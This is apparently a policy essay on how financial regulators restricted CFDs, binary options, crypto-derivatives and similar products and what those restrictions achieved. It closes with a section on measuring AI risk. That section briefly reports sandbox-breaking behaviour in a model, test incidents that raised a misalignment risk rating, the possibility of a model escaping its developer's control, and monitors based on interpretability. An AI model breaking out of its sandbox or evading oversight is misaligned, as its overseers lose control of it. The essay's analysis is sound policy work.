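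### Leverage and costs

Leverage was a large part of that problem. Suppose two clients each deposit €1,000 and bet that an asset's price will rise, one with leverage of 30 to 1 and the other with 200 to 1. The price then suddenly drops 1%.

| | 30 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the position | €30,000 | €200,000 |
| Loss after a 1% fall | €300 | €2,000 |
| What remains of the deposit | €700 | Nothing, and the client owes €1,000 |

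The second client's loss exceeds the deposit once the price falls by more than 0.5%. If the price fell gradually, the broker would normally close the position before then, but it cannot do so if the price jumps past that point. On 15 January 2015 the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the value of the franc against the euro, and the exchange rate moved abruptly. BaFin described one client who had deposited about €2,800 at leverage of 400 to 1 and lost €280,000. The position was worth about €1.1 million, so a move of 25% was enough to cause that loss.

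Leverage also makes trading more expensive, because brokers usually charge fees on the whole position. If the broker in the example charged 0.05%, the first client would pay €15, or 1.5% of the deposit. The second would pay €100 and need to earn 10% on the deposit to break even. In the Norwegian study, transaction costs averaged 37% of the money clients had put down.

Regulators therefore knew how many people were losing money and had a good explanation of why. ESMA also objected that CFDs were complex and not very transparent, but it never had to rely on that objection alone. Brokers set their own prices, which could differ from those in the underlying market, and added several kinds of charges, so clients could not easily check what they were paying.

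### Earlier measures

ESMA and the European Banking Authority had warned the public in February 2013 that people could lose far more on CFDs than they invested. ESMA issued another warning in July 2016. Meanwhile, national regulators tried a range of measures:

- Poland capped leverage at 100 to 1 in July 2015.
- Belgium banned sales of CFDs and binary options traded outside regulated venues to retail clients in August 2016.
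- Cyprus set a limit of 50 to 1 in November 2016, but experienced clients could ask for more.
- France restricted advertising from December 2016.
- Spain, from March 2017, required clients buying highly leveraged CFDs to state, in their own handwriting or in a recording, that they knew the regulator considered the product unsuitable for them.
- Germany, in May 2017, banned CFDs that could leave retail clients owing more than they had paid in.

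The regulator had figures from before and after Poland's cap of 100 to 1. The share of active clients who lost money was 80% in 2014, 82% in 2015, 79% in 2016 and 80% in 2017. The cap apparently made no difference to this share, though it may have reduced how much some clients lost.

National regulators also could not solve the problem alone, because brokers sold across borders over the internet. Several regulators told ESMA that restrictions in Belgium and France were likely to push brokers to seek clients in other countries. Between 2016 and 2017, the number of brokers specialising in cross-border sales of CFDs to retail clients rose from 103 to 138 in Cyprus and from 117 to 143 in the UK. ESMA estimated that retail accounts with European providers of CFDs and binary options grew from 1.5 million in 2015 to about 2.2 million in 2017.

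Existing EU rules required brokers to check whether a client had enough knowledge and experience for the product, but a client who failed the check could still trade after a warning. The FCA had told British brokers about failings in their checks, and when it looked again in late 2016, a significant number had not fixed them.

### The limits on CFDs

ESMA's restriction had five parts:

- Leverage caps. The limit was 30 to 1 for major currency pairs, 20 to 1 for other currency pairs, gold and major share indices, 10 to 1 for other commodities and share indices, 5 to 1 for individual shares and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies.
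- Margin close-out. The broker had to start closing a client's positions once the money in the account, counting gains and losses on open positions, fell below half the required deposit.
- Negative balance protection. A client could not lose more than the money in the CFD account.
- A ban on incentives. Brokers could no longer offer bonuses or gifts to encourage trading. Some had offered holidays and cars.
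- A risk warning. Each broker had to state what percentage of its own retail accounts had lost money over the past 12 months and update the figure every quarter.

At 30 to 1, the close-out rule would take effect after a fall of about 1.7%, when the client in the earlier example had lost half of the €1,000. If the price jumped much further before the broker could act, negative balance protection would stop the client from owing anything.

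ESMA set lower caps for assets whose prices moved more. According to its *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020), it set them with reference to a 5% chance that price movements would force a position to close. It could do this because markets had years of price data. No one had to predict what an individual client would do.

The risk warning made brokers continue the measurement that regulators had begun. A new broker with no record of its own had to quote the range of 74% to 89%. An equivalent rule for an AI feature would require the developer to measure a stated harm among its own users and publish the result, provided someone could define the harm as clearly as a loss of money.

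Two respondents to ESMA's later review argued that particular brokers caused the trouble and that stricter rules for those firms would have been more proportionate. ESMA replied that high leverage and inadequate protection against debts were common across the European market. ESMA's reply is reasonable on those two features but weaker on aggressive selling, which can vary widely between firms.

### The ban on binary options

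Clients lost less on binary options than on CFDs, yet ESMA treated binary options more harshly. In an act separate from its act on CFDs, BaFin listed the evidence that other regulators had sent to ESMA. In Cyprus, 87% of sampled accounts lost money in the first eight months of 2017, and the average loss was about €480. Italian clients lost about €590 on average. British clients lost between £400 and £1,200, though they appear to have made a profit before fees.

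Cyprus estimated that its firms had 401,378 active binary options clients in mid-2017, up from 140,205 in 2015. But growth and loss rates do not explain why ESMA banned binary options and only limited contracts for difference.

The better explanation for the ban is that ESMA could not find a feature of binary options to fix. A CFD with less leverage can still be a usable product, but providers priced binary options so that clients would lose on average, and clients who placed more bets were therefore more likely to lose overall. The provider usually took the other side of the bet and set the price that decided who won. ESMA also saw little genuine use for the product, because a fixed payment is a poor way to insure against a loss that could be any size. It concluded that nothing milder than a ban would solve these problems.

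ESMA could identify all this from the product's terms and the provider's business model. It listed complexity and lack of transparency among its reasons, and clients had trouble estimating the odds, but ESMA itself understood the product well enough to say what was wrong with it.

ESMA later exempted some long-term, fully hedged binary options from its ban, which shows that it gave little weight to complexity alone. *Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) accepted that these products were about as complex as other binary options, but ESMA's reasons for expecting harm did not apply to them. The provider did not gain when the client lost. National regulators who supervised such products had found no reported cases of significant harm to individual clients, and BaFin had received no complaints about the main type.

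### Renewal and handover

ESMA renewed its limits on CFDs without proving its case again each time. Before the first renewal, in *Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018), it surveyed national regulators and found no evidence that contradicted its original concern. It also noted that no EU regulator had yet adopted its own measure under the new rules. The only change was a shorter risk warning for advertisements with a character limit.

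By the time ESMA's measures lapsed in July 2019, many national regulators had permanent versions ready. Germany's limits on CFDs were equivalent in scope to ESMA's and took effect on 1 August, immediately after ESMA's expired. Britain's began the same day. The FCA also extended its rules to options that work like CFDs, and ESMA noted that firms selling them would have until 1 September to prepare. ESMA wanted every national measure to be at least as strict as its own. A broker selling abroad had to follow the rules of the client's country, even if its home country's rules were looser.

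The national limits still apply to some new products. In February 2026 ESMA reminded firms that perpetual futures were likely to count as CFDs, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA reminds firms of their obligations under CFD product intervention measures* (2026). Perpetual futures give leveraged exposure to assets such as cryptocurrencies and often have no expiry date. Calling the product a future would not exempt it if it met the definition of a CFD.

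### Britain's bonds

The FCA first used its temporary power in 2014, on contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos. These are bank bonds that turn into shares or lose some or all of their value if the bank's capital falls below a set level. Lloyds Banking Group had issued an early version in 2009. From 1 October 2014 the FCA stopped firms from selling CoCos to ordinary retail clients for a year, but still allowed sales to professional, wealthy and sophisticated investors. It later replaced the temporary rules with permanent ones.

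The FCA imposed this restriction because it thought that CoCos were risky and highly complex, and that low interest rates might tempt people to buy them for their high returns. It did not rely on a record of losses among retail clients. This is the clearest case of a regulator acting early, but the danger was already known. Each bond's terms specified what would happen if the bank got into trouble. The uncertainty was about how often that would happen and who would own the bonds when it did.

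Speculative mini-bonds are almost the opposite case. A mini-bond is usually a loan that members of the public make directly to a company, and the bond may be hard to resell. According to Michelmores' *Speculative mini-bonds FCA marketing ban begins*, London Capital & Finance failed in 2019 after using false claims to market more than £230 million of mini-bonds to at least 11,000 retail investors, an average of about £20,000 each.

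The FCA then banned the mass marketing of speculative mini-bonds from 1 January 2020, without consulting first. Firms could still promote them to wealthy or sophisticated investors, but had to disclose all costs and warn that buyers could lose everything. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA temporary intervention on the marketing of speculative mini-bonds to retail investors* (2019) reports that the FCA was responding to the collapse and to wider concerns about high-risk products that retail investors found hard to understand. The FCA later moved to make the ban permanent.

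The FCA considered opacity mainly when deciding which bonds to cover. It aimed the ban at "more complex and opaque arrangements", meaning those where the issuer used the money to lend to someone else, invest in other companies, or buy or develop property. An investor in such a bond would have to judge investments that someone else had yet to choose. The FCA could identify these bonds by where the money went, without measuring how well anyone understood them. A rule for AI could similarly name an observable feature, such as long-term memory, so that officials would not have to decide whether a chatbot was "too opaque".

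### Crypto-derivatives

From 6 January 2021, the FCA banned the sale to retail clients of derivatives and exchange-traded notes based on certain cryptoassets. An exchange-traded note is a debt security that tracks the price of an asset and trades on an exchange. The FCA had warned about the risks of cryptocurrency CFDs in November 2017, so retail clients had been able to buy some of these products for at least three years.

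The FCA's central reason for the ban was that retail clients could not reliably assess the products' value and risks. The FCA's *Prohibiting the sale to retail clients of investment products that reference cryptoassets* (2020) explains that cryptoassets had no reliable basis for valuation, their prices were extremely volatile, and the markets where people traded them suffered from abuse and financial crime. It adds that retail clients understood cryptoassets poorly and had no clear need for investments based on them.

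The first cause goes beyond the usual complaint that products confuse clients. A client who does not understand a pension can ask an adviser to value it. But according to Peasland's *FCA prohibits sale of investments referencing cryptoassets to retail clients*, the FCA thought that cryptoassets had no intrinsic value and that the models used to price them were subjective and varied significantly. If so, an adviser would have no reliable way to value them either. The FCA called cryptoassets "opaque, complex and unreliable as reference assets" for retail investments, as quoted in BCLP's *FCA bans sale of cryptoasset investment products to retail customers* (2020).

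This resembles the position of an AI developer that cannot work out how its own model will behave. In both cases, telling the user more would not solve the problem, because nobody has the information that matters. But the comparison is incomplete, because a crypto-derivative has written terms, unlike a trained model.

The FCA also had evidence of harm. When it announced the ban, it said that clients were losing money on crypto-derivatives "on a significant scale". LiquidityFinder's *FCA Publishes Policy Statement* (2020) reports the FCA's estimate that the ban could reduce harm by between £19 million and £101 million a year. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so the case shows that a regulator can ban a product while quite uncertain about the size of the harm, provided it has good reason to think the harm is real.

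Difficulty of valuation probably could not have justified the ban by itself. Gold and currencies pay no dividends either, and people disagree about what they should be worth, yet retail clients could still buy CFDs based on them. ESMA had also worried in 2018 that cryptocurrency prices were hard for retail clients to assess, but it only capped leverage at 2 to 1, so the ban must also have depended on other judgments.

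The ban was also narrow. People could still buy the underlying cryptoassets, which were no easier to value than the derivatives, as Mondaq's *FCA prohibits retail sale of cryptoderivatives* points out. Existing investors could keep their holdings indefinitely. The ban's scope was narrow partly because the regulatory perimeter gave the FCA much less power over the underlying assets than over the derivatives.

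### Reopening crypto notes

On 8 October 2025 the FCA let retail clients buy crypto exchange-traded notes again, provided the notes traded on an FCA-approved UK exchange. It kept the ban on crypto-derivatives.

The FCA said the market had developed since the ban and people now understood the notes better. Its rules on promoting high-risk investments would also apply. But in 2023 Parliament had also given the FCA a new secondary objective of supporting economic growth and international competitiveness. While consulting on lifting the ban, the FCA said it wanted to support the growth and competitiveness of the UK's crypto sector.

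Nobody found a reliable way to value Bitcoin between 2020 and 2025. If that problem alone had justified the FCA's ban in 2020, it would still have justified it in 2025. The FCA's change of policy makes more sense if it had always weighed the problem against other factors, such as how the notes traded and what protections buyers had. A note without leverage is also less dangerous than a leveraged CFD on the same asset, which may be why the FCA lifted the ban on notes but kept it for CFDs.

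This suggests that a regulator could lift a restriction on an AI product before anyone fully explains the model, if experience and safeguards have made the product acceptable. It also shows that a regulator's view of the same uncertainty can change when its legal duties change.

### Australia's binary options and Germany's turbos

When ASIC banned binary options for retail clients from 3 May 2021, it already had Europe's example and its own evidence of harm. Its reviews in 2017 and 2019 had found that about 80% of retail clients lost money on them. Like ESMA, ASIC blamed the product's design, including the all-or-nothing payment, the very short terms and the expected loss on each bet.

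European regulators took much longer to act on turbos. A turbo is a leveraged certificate, usually issued by a bank, that becomes worthless or nearly so if the price of the underlying asset reaches a set level. A buyer cannot lose more than the purchase price. ESMA left turbos out of its limits on CFDs in March 2018. It saw both similarities and differences between the two products, and promised to act if turbos began to cause the same kind of harm across Europe.

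By the time ESMA reviewed its measures in 2019, some respondents had seen clients moving from CFDs to other leveraged products, and one specifically mentioned turbos. The Netherlands proposed restrictions on turbos in 2021. That June, ESMA found the Dutch measures justified and proportionate, and encouraged other national regulators to check whether turbos posed similar risks in their own markets.

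BaFin studied its own market and found that about 74% of retail clients lost money on turbos between 2019 and 2023, roughly €3.4 billion in total. It proposed to keep turbos on sale with a standard risk warning, a test of clients' knowledge and a ban on incentives to trade. ESMA published its opinion on the proposal on 24 November 2025, more than seven years after it had decided to monitor turbos. By then BaFin had a large body of evidence, but clients had kept losing money for several more years while it accumulated.

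### Known losses and uncertainty

| Restriction | Minimum time on sale beforehand | Evidence of harm | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA, CFDs (2018) | 9 years | 74% to 89% of accounts lost money | One of several reasons |
| ESMA, binary options (2018) | 3 years | 74% to 87% of clients or accounts lost money | One of several reasons |
| FCA, CoCos (2014) | 5 years | No record of retail losses relied on | Complexity was a main reason, alongside a known danger |
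| FCA, mini-bonds (2020) | Several years | Collapse of a large issuer | Helped define which bonds to cover |
| FCA, crypto-derivatives (2021) | 3 years | Significant losses; estimated future harm of £19 million to £101 million a year | A central reason |
| ASIC, binary options (2021) | 4 years | About 80% of clients lost money | Secondary to the product's design |
| BaFin, turbos (proposal of 2025) | 7 years | About 74% of clients lost money | Secondary to measured losses |

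In four of these seven cases, the regulator knew roughly what share of clients had lost money. The mini-bond restriction followed a collapse, and the FCA had evidence of losses on crypto-derivatives, though it was unsure how large future harm would be. Only the restriction on CoCos relied mainly on a forecast. No regulator in the seven cases acted solely because nobody understood the product.

Seven cases are too few to show that regulators always behave this way. The law partly explains the pattern, because a regulator that has to justify a restriction as proportionate will prefer cases where it can measure the losses. Losses are also unusually easy to measure in finance, since brokers record every client's gains and losses. Regulators may have left other opaque products alone because they could not measure the harm, and such products would not appear in the table.

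A regulator with the power to intervene may not use it in time. ESMA acted quickly, agreeing its measures less than three months after its power began in January 2018. The FCA had been able to restrict CFDs since April 2013, and its analysis in 2014 found that 82% of sampled clients lost money, but it did not propose leverage limits until December 2016. It then waited while ESMA considered limits for the whole EU, and its own rules took effect in August 2019.

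Britain was slow to act on binary options for a different reason. The FCA was not responsible for them until January 2018, regardless of what it knew about the losses. An AI regulator could lose years either by waiting for better evidence about a product it can already restrict or because a product it sees causing harm is outside its remit.

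## Did the restrictions reduce harm?

Retail clients' total losses on CFDs fell sharply after Australia restricted the product, but the restrictions explain only part of the fall. Some clients left the market, some moved to brokers abroad, and some gave up their retail status. The most reliable evidence comes from an earlier American limit on leverage, which reduced losses for the traders who had borrowed most.

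### Australia's first six months

ASIC's limits on CFDs took effect on 29 March 2021 and closely followed ESMA's. Brokers had typically offered leverage of 500 to 1 on major currency pairs, and they could now offer retail clients no more than 30 to 1. When ASIC (2022) extended the order to May 2027, it used data from more than 60 brokers to compare the first six months with the year before. The quarterly averages had changed a great deal:

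- Retail clients' total net losses fell 91%, from A$372 million to A$33 million.
- The number of loss-making accounts fell 51%.
- Forced close-outs of clients' positions fell 87%.
- Accounts fell into debt 88% less often.

This comparison has no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the order. ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021), a consultation paper with data from 59 brokers, contains quarterly figures that show how much the choice of baseline matters. Subtracting winners' profits from losers' losses gives these results:

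| Period | Net retail loss |
|---|---|
| April to June 2020 | A$594 million |
| July to September 2020 | A$561 million |
| October to December 2020 | A$88 million |
| January to 28 March 2021 | A$243 million |
| 29 March to June 2021 (order in force) | A$22 million |

Net losses fell by 84% between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, months before the order took effect. The baseline year also began during the pandemic's market turmoil and included part of a five-week period in March and April 2020 when retail clients of 13 brokers lost more than A$774 million. Net losses in the first quarter under the order were 94% below the average for the baseline year, but about 75% below the last quarter of 2020.

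Clients also traded much less. Retail clients opened CFDs worth about A$4 trillion a quarter in the year before the order and A$0.66 trillion in the first quarter under it. If they had kept losing the same amount per dollar traded, their net losses would have been

A$372 million × 0.66 ÷ 4 = about A$61 million

Lower volume alone could therefore account for a fall of more than 80%. That doesn't count against the order, because ASIC wanted clients to take smaller positions. But clients who take smaller positions are better off only if they haven't moved the rest of their betting elsewhere.

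### ASIC's comparison group

ASIC tried to separate the order's effect from changes in the market by comparing retail clients with wholesale clients, the Australian term for professional and sophisticated investors. The order did not cover wholesale clients. Between the last quarter before the order and the first quarter under it, the share of retail accounts that lost money fell from 63% to 50%. Among wholesale accounts it stayed at 63%. The share of retail accounts with a forced close-out fell from 18% to 5%, while the wholesale share rose from 22% to 24%.

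ASIC concluded with high confidence that the order had caused both improvements. The statistical analysis was inconclusive on accounts falling into debt. It also examined how many accounts did badly, so it does not show how much of the fall in total losses the order caused.

The mix of retail clients was changing at the same time. Active wholesale accounts rose from 1,357 to 12,328 in a year, and ASIC's surveillance indicated that brokers had reclassified most of the new accounts from retail. If the clients who left the retail group were more likely to lose money, the figures for those who stayed would improve even if nobody was better off.

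A rough calculation suggests that clients leaving the retail group do not fully explain the lower share of loss-making retail accounts. ASIC found that six brokers had moved about 50,000 foreign retail clients to subsidiaries abroad. If all of them, and all of the roughly 11,000 additional wholesale clients, had stayed in the retail group and lost money, about 57% of retail accounts would have made losses. That is still below the 59% in the best quarter of the previous year. But ASIC had asked only ten brokers about moves abroad, so the true number of departures could be much higher.

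### Three years later

More recent figures are less encouraging. ASIC's *Risky business* (REP 828, 2026) reports that in the financial year 2023–24, retail clients who lost money lost a total of A$458 million and those who made money gained A$172 million, a net loss of A$286 million. The table divides each period's net loss by the number of active clients or accounts.

| | Year before the order | First quarter under the order | 2023–24 |
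|---|---|---|---|
| Active retail clients or accounts per quarter | 512,000 | 358,000 | 110,000 |
| Net loss per quarter | A$372 million | A$22 million | A$71 million |
| Net loss per active client or account | A$726 | A$63 | A$650 |

Total losses and the number of clients were both still about 80% lower than before the order, and the average loss per client had fallen by only about a tenth.

These figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier ones measure changes in account value, including open positions, while the later ones measure realised gains and losses. Foreign clients, who held about three-quarters of active retail accounts in mid-2020, also tended to trade less than Australians. If most of the clients who left were foreign, average losses among those who remained would probably have been larger even if their behaviour had not changed. The saving per client could therefore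 be larger than a tenth, but the first six months were clearly a poor guide to later years.

The share of clients who lose money over a full year seems to have hardly changed. In 2017, brokers told ASIC that 63% of clients lost money on currency CFDs and 72% on other CFDs. In 2023–24, the figure for all CFDs was 68%. Poland's regulator had also found little change after it capped leverage at 100 to 1.

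### American and European traders

*Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) had a better comparison group. In October 2010 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50 to 1 on major pairs and 20 to 1 on others, while European regulators still let brokers choose their own limits.

The data came from a social network for currency traders. The network collected members' records directly from their brokers, so members could not report only their successes. Heimer and Simsek compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 Europeans between May 2010 and April 2011. The two groups were similar in age, experience and trading style, and their trading had risen and fallen together before the cap.

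A calmer market would have helped both groups, so the European change can stand in for what would have happened to the Americans without the cap. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (US after − US before) − (Europe after − Europe before)

| | Average monthly return before the cap | After the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American traders | −17% | −10% | +7 points |
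| European traders | −15% | −12% | +3 points |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the cap's effect would appear to be the full seven points. Heimer and Simsek estimate it at five, although the rounded figures in the table give four.

The cap had the most effect on traders who used a lot of leverage. Before the cap, the fifth of American traders with the highest leverage lost an average of 44% a month. The cap improved their monthly return by about 18 percentage points relative to traders with low leverage, after allowing for the change in Europe, which reduced their losses by about 40%. Traders who used little leverage saw no significant change, as one would expect if the cap caused the improvement.

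American traders' volume also fell by 23% relative to the Europeans'. Most of the improvement in returns came from trading less, because traders paid the broker's spread (the gap between its buying and selling prices) on less volume. They did not become much better at predicting exchange rates.

As a check, Heimer and Simsek looked at an earlier announcement, in January 2010, that the regulator wanted to cap leverage at 10 to 1. Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year peak, but trading volume and returns did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging for some other reason. It is also evidence against relying on warnings, since traders seem to have noticed the regulator's concern and traded as before.

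The study has weaknesses too. The median trader supplied only four months of data. Members of a social network may differ from other traders, although the study found similar losses from leverage in a large broker's records. The effect on volume was much smaller from February 2011. The data also would not have included trades in accounts that members had not linked to the network.

Even so, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the Australian totals, because the comparison group stayed outside the rule and brokers checked where their clients lived. It can't show how well the later ESMA and ASIC packages worked as a whole, because they set tighter limits than the American ones and added other protections at the same time. An AI regulator could create a similar comparison by applying a restriction to some users a few months before the rest.

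### Europe's results

ESMA (2020) surveyed national regulators on the effects of its CFD limits. Compared with the same period a year earlier, there were fewer retail accounts, less trading and less client money in the accounts. Forced close-outs fell, and accounts went into debt less often and by smaller amounts. Clients also paid significantly lower costs on average.

The share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. This fits the American finding that a leverage cap mainly reduces the size of losses and the cost of trading. A regulator might conclude that the limits had failed if it judged them by the percentage of clients losing money, which is the figure brokers must print in their risk warnings.

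ESMA gave the direction of these changes but few figures, and its comparison had no control group. The authorised retail market for binary options in the EU had almost disappeared, and regulators reported few breaches of the ban. Consumers may still have lost money with unauthorised sellers.

### Margin discounts

A restriction can work only if firms follow it. ASIC (2026) announced in January that more than half of Australia's CFD sector had breached its order by offering "margin discounts" to clients who held opposing positions.

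Suppose a client bets A$100,000 that a major share index will rise and A$80,000 that it will fall. The order requires a deposit of 5% on each position, or A$9,000. A broker that gave a margin discount might ask for 5% of the difference between the positions, or A$1,000. Other brokers charged margin only on the larger position, which would make the deposit A$5,000.

The discount can harm the client even though gains on A$80,000 of one position cancel losses on the other. The client pays spreads and overnight funding charges on A$180,000 of positions but can gain from a net position of only A$20,000. The danger increases when the client closes one side. If the client closed the A$80,000 position, the required deposit would rise from A$1,000 to A$5,000. An account holding A$2,000 would then have less than half the required amount, and the broker would have to start closing the remaining position.

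ASIC identified the practice in 2024 and in July, more than three years after the order took effect, told brokers to stop. After ASIC intervened, 28 brokers refunded over A$36 million in charges, with interest. Two others had broken the leverage limits more directly and refunded over A$1.3 million. Including a separate refund for an unsuitable product, more than 38,000 investors received nearly A$40 million.

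The refunds show that ASIC could correct breaches once it found them. But many brokers broke the rules even though the leverage limits were simple numbers and ASIC already licensed the brokers. The same review found more than 70 million errors in brokers' transaction reports. ASIC had not used those reports to evaluate the order in 2021, but the errors are a reason to be cautious about any figures that brokers supply.

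### Wholesale clients

Retail clients could keep their high leverage by becoming wholesale clients, and brokers had an incentive to help them. The order banned gifts and rebates that encouraged retail clients to trade, but not those for wholesale clients. From the quarter before the order took effect to the quarter after, the value of these benefits fell from A$11.6 million to A$2 million for retail clients and rose from A$14.6 million to A$20.3 million for wholesale clients. In the first quarter under the order, the value of CFDs issued to wholesale clients was almost twice the value issued to retail clients.

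By 2023–24, wholesale clients made up 6% of CFD clients but had a combined net loss of A$519 million, compared with A$286 million for retail clients. Clients whom the order did not protect therefore had nearly two-thirds of the measured net losses. Some of them were presumably true professionals who would have traded the same way without the order. ASIC did not publish wholesale losses for the baseline year, so nobody can tell from its figures how much of the A$519 million had moved from the retail market.

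National regulators in the EU also reported that more clients were being reclassified as professional at their own request. Some respondents to ESMA's review said firms promoted this option or were too flexible in granting it.

ESMA found no evidence that any group of retail clients lost less money or lost less often, and results did not differ systematically with the number of trades a client had made. In Australia in 2023–24, 64% of the least active retail clients lost money after fees, compared with 76% of the most active. These findings weaken the usual argument for letting people opt out, which is that experienced traders can look after themselves. A regulator that exempts experienced users should check that experience reduces the harm.

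### Brokers abroad and other products

The six Australian brokers moved their foreign clients abroad, typically to subsidiaries in places without similar restrictions. Those clients disappeared from the Australian figures, although many could presumably keep trading on the old terms. The moves may still have served ASIC's purpose of protecting people in Australia, but they should not count as harm prevented.

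ESMA also found that clients in the EU were dealing with firms outside it. A firm without EU authorisation may serve an EU client only if the client approaches it first, but some appeared to be seeking out clients. Respondents described EU firms that referred clients to brokers in other countries or set up offshore departments. ESMA did not estimate how many clients had moved to firms outside the EU or how much they lost.

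Some individual traders told ASIC that they had switched to cryptocurrency or applied for wholesale status because of the order. These reports are anecdotal, but respondents in Europe had also seen CFD clients move to other leveraged products.

Turbos are the best-documented possible substitute for CFDs. BaFin measured heavy losses among German clients who traded turbos from 2019 to 2023, after ESMA's CFD limits began, but its figures do not show how many of those clients would otherwise have traded CFDs. Perpetual futures may also be a substitute, but ESMA's reminder to firms about them gave no figure for how many clients had switched.

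BaFin also imposed restrictions on ordinary futures in September 2022. FESE objected that a future's leverage depends on the initial margin required for each contract, so regulators should not treat high leverage as a danger in itself. When regulators extend restrictions to related products, they leave fewer substitutes available but are more likely to restrict products that already have adequate safeguards.

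Risky versions of a product can also remain available after it is restricted. ASIC described CFDs on options as effectively "double leveraged", because an option already magnifies changes in the price of another asset. In 2023–24, 85% of the retail clients who traded these CFDs lost money.

### Gaps in ESMA's powers

Some gaps came from the law. ESMA's power covered investment firms but not fund management companies, so if ESMA banned investment firms from selling a type of fund to retail clients, the company managing the fund could still sell it to them directly. ESMA warned of this in January 2017, a year before its power began, and in 2020 it asked the Commission to close the gap. It did not report any case of a manager exploiting the gap.

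The three-month limit on ESMA's measures also made it hard for firms to set budgets or plan ahead, according to an industry association, because brokers had to change their business arrangements for rules that might soon lapse. ESMA had announced the measures in March 2018, and firms had until July or August to comply. Other industry respondents liked the limit, and some thought repeated renewals undermined the temporary nature of the power.

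National regulators then had to replace ESMA's measures one by one. ESMA issued 51 opinions on their proposals. Many of the proposals copied ESMA's rules, and it asked the Commission to stop requiring an opinion in such cases. It also wanted clearer rules on which restrictions applied when a broker in one country served clients in another, and on which regulator should enforce them.

### Costs to firms and clients

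The Australian restrictions cost brokers less to implement than ASIC had expected. Brokers reported set-up costs of A$4.7 million and running costs of A$3.6 million a year, compared with estimates of A$20.1 million and A$9 million. These figures exclude lost revenue, which was probably a much larger cost to brokers. ASIC counted 50 licensed firms issuing CFDs in 2023–24, down from more than 60 in 2021, although it had cancelled six of the licences.

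Heimer and Simsek found that American currency brokers' capital above the legal minimum fell by about 25% relative to that of brokers in other markets. The brokers did not respond by widening their spreads relative to interbank prices. But nearly 25 firms served retail currency traders when the cap began, and only four were left by the time of the study. Heimer and Simsek suspected that lost revenue had caused much of this concentration, which could eventually reduce choice or raise prices.

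The European evidence on innovation is thin. Only ten respondents answered ESMA's request for evidence, and eight were firms or industry associations with an interest in looser rules. One CFD provider said it had cut its marketing and innovation budget after its revenue fell, and some respondents mentioned new charges, such as fees for inactive accounts. Uncertainty about the binary options ban also led issuers to treat some similar products differently, which limited what investors could buy.

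Heimer and Simsek argue that the American cap probably made society better off. When traders bet against one another, one side gains what the other loses, but handling the bets takes people and equipment that could be used for something else. This reasoning leaves out the enjoyment people get from trading, and it applies less well to people who use CFDs to insure against a fall in the value of their shares. ASIC expected its order to make such insurance more expensive but did not measure by how much.

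ASIC also collected its figures broker by broker, so they do not show what happened to clients who disappeared from them. The order benefited any who stopped speculating and saved the money, but not any who lost the same amount with an offshore broker. To tell these groups apart, a regulator would have to follow a sample of clients across brokers, countries and products, starting before the restriction took effect.

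## Can AI risks be measured well enough to trigger a restriction?

When ESMA restricted CFDs, it had figures showing that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money. An AI regulator could collect evidence at least as good for some harms, particularly those that affect many ordinary users, but not for a rare disaster caused by a model escaping its developer's control. Developers use tests to assess that risk instead, and the results are becoming harder to interpret.

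### What a regulator could count

An AI developer's records show what its chatbot wrote, but usually not what the user did next or how it turned out, whereas a broker's records show what each client lost. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that checks on AI almost everywhere examine what a model produces and neglect what happens to people as a result. Most of those checks also take place before release, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that testers cannot fully anticipate at that stage how a system will behave in complex social settings. Regulators have even less information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators cannot directly observe a model's capabilities or its users' satisfaction, so they rely on published scores, incident reports and news coverage.

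A regulator could collect the missing figures for many harms. It could have pension experts mark a sample of a chatbot's answers, ask banks how often fraudsters had used a cloned voice, or follow a group of users over time. Each method would produce a rate that the regulator could compare between products.

Developers already measure some dangerous abilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an Anthropic test on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, found 81.3%. The test is good evidence of what Mythos can do. To estimate harm, a regulator would also need to know how many people would use it to attack somebody and how many would use it to repair software before attackers can exploit its flaws,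 as Firefox's makers have done.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives its conclusions in words. For example, it argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A month later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

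These judgements may be sensible, but a regulator could not use them in a cost-benefit analysis without knowing whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the newest model, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes". He also complains that Anthropic has not made clear what test result would have put the model in its next category of biological risk.

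Mehta has proposed a number for the possible scale of the damage:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. The formula multiplies both scores by the computing power used in training. A model trained with 100 units of computing power that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach gets a result of 10, and doubling its reach would double the result. The formula could help a regulator decide which models to examine first. It doesn't estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, so a regulator cannot use it to calculate expected harm.

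### How far developers can explain their models

A regulator would not need a record of past harm if it could find the danger by inspecting the product, as the FCA could by reading the terms of CoCos. Interpretability research does not yet let anyone inspect an AI model this way.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, by breaking them into components and working out how the components produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main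 defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

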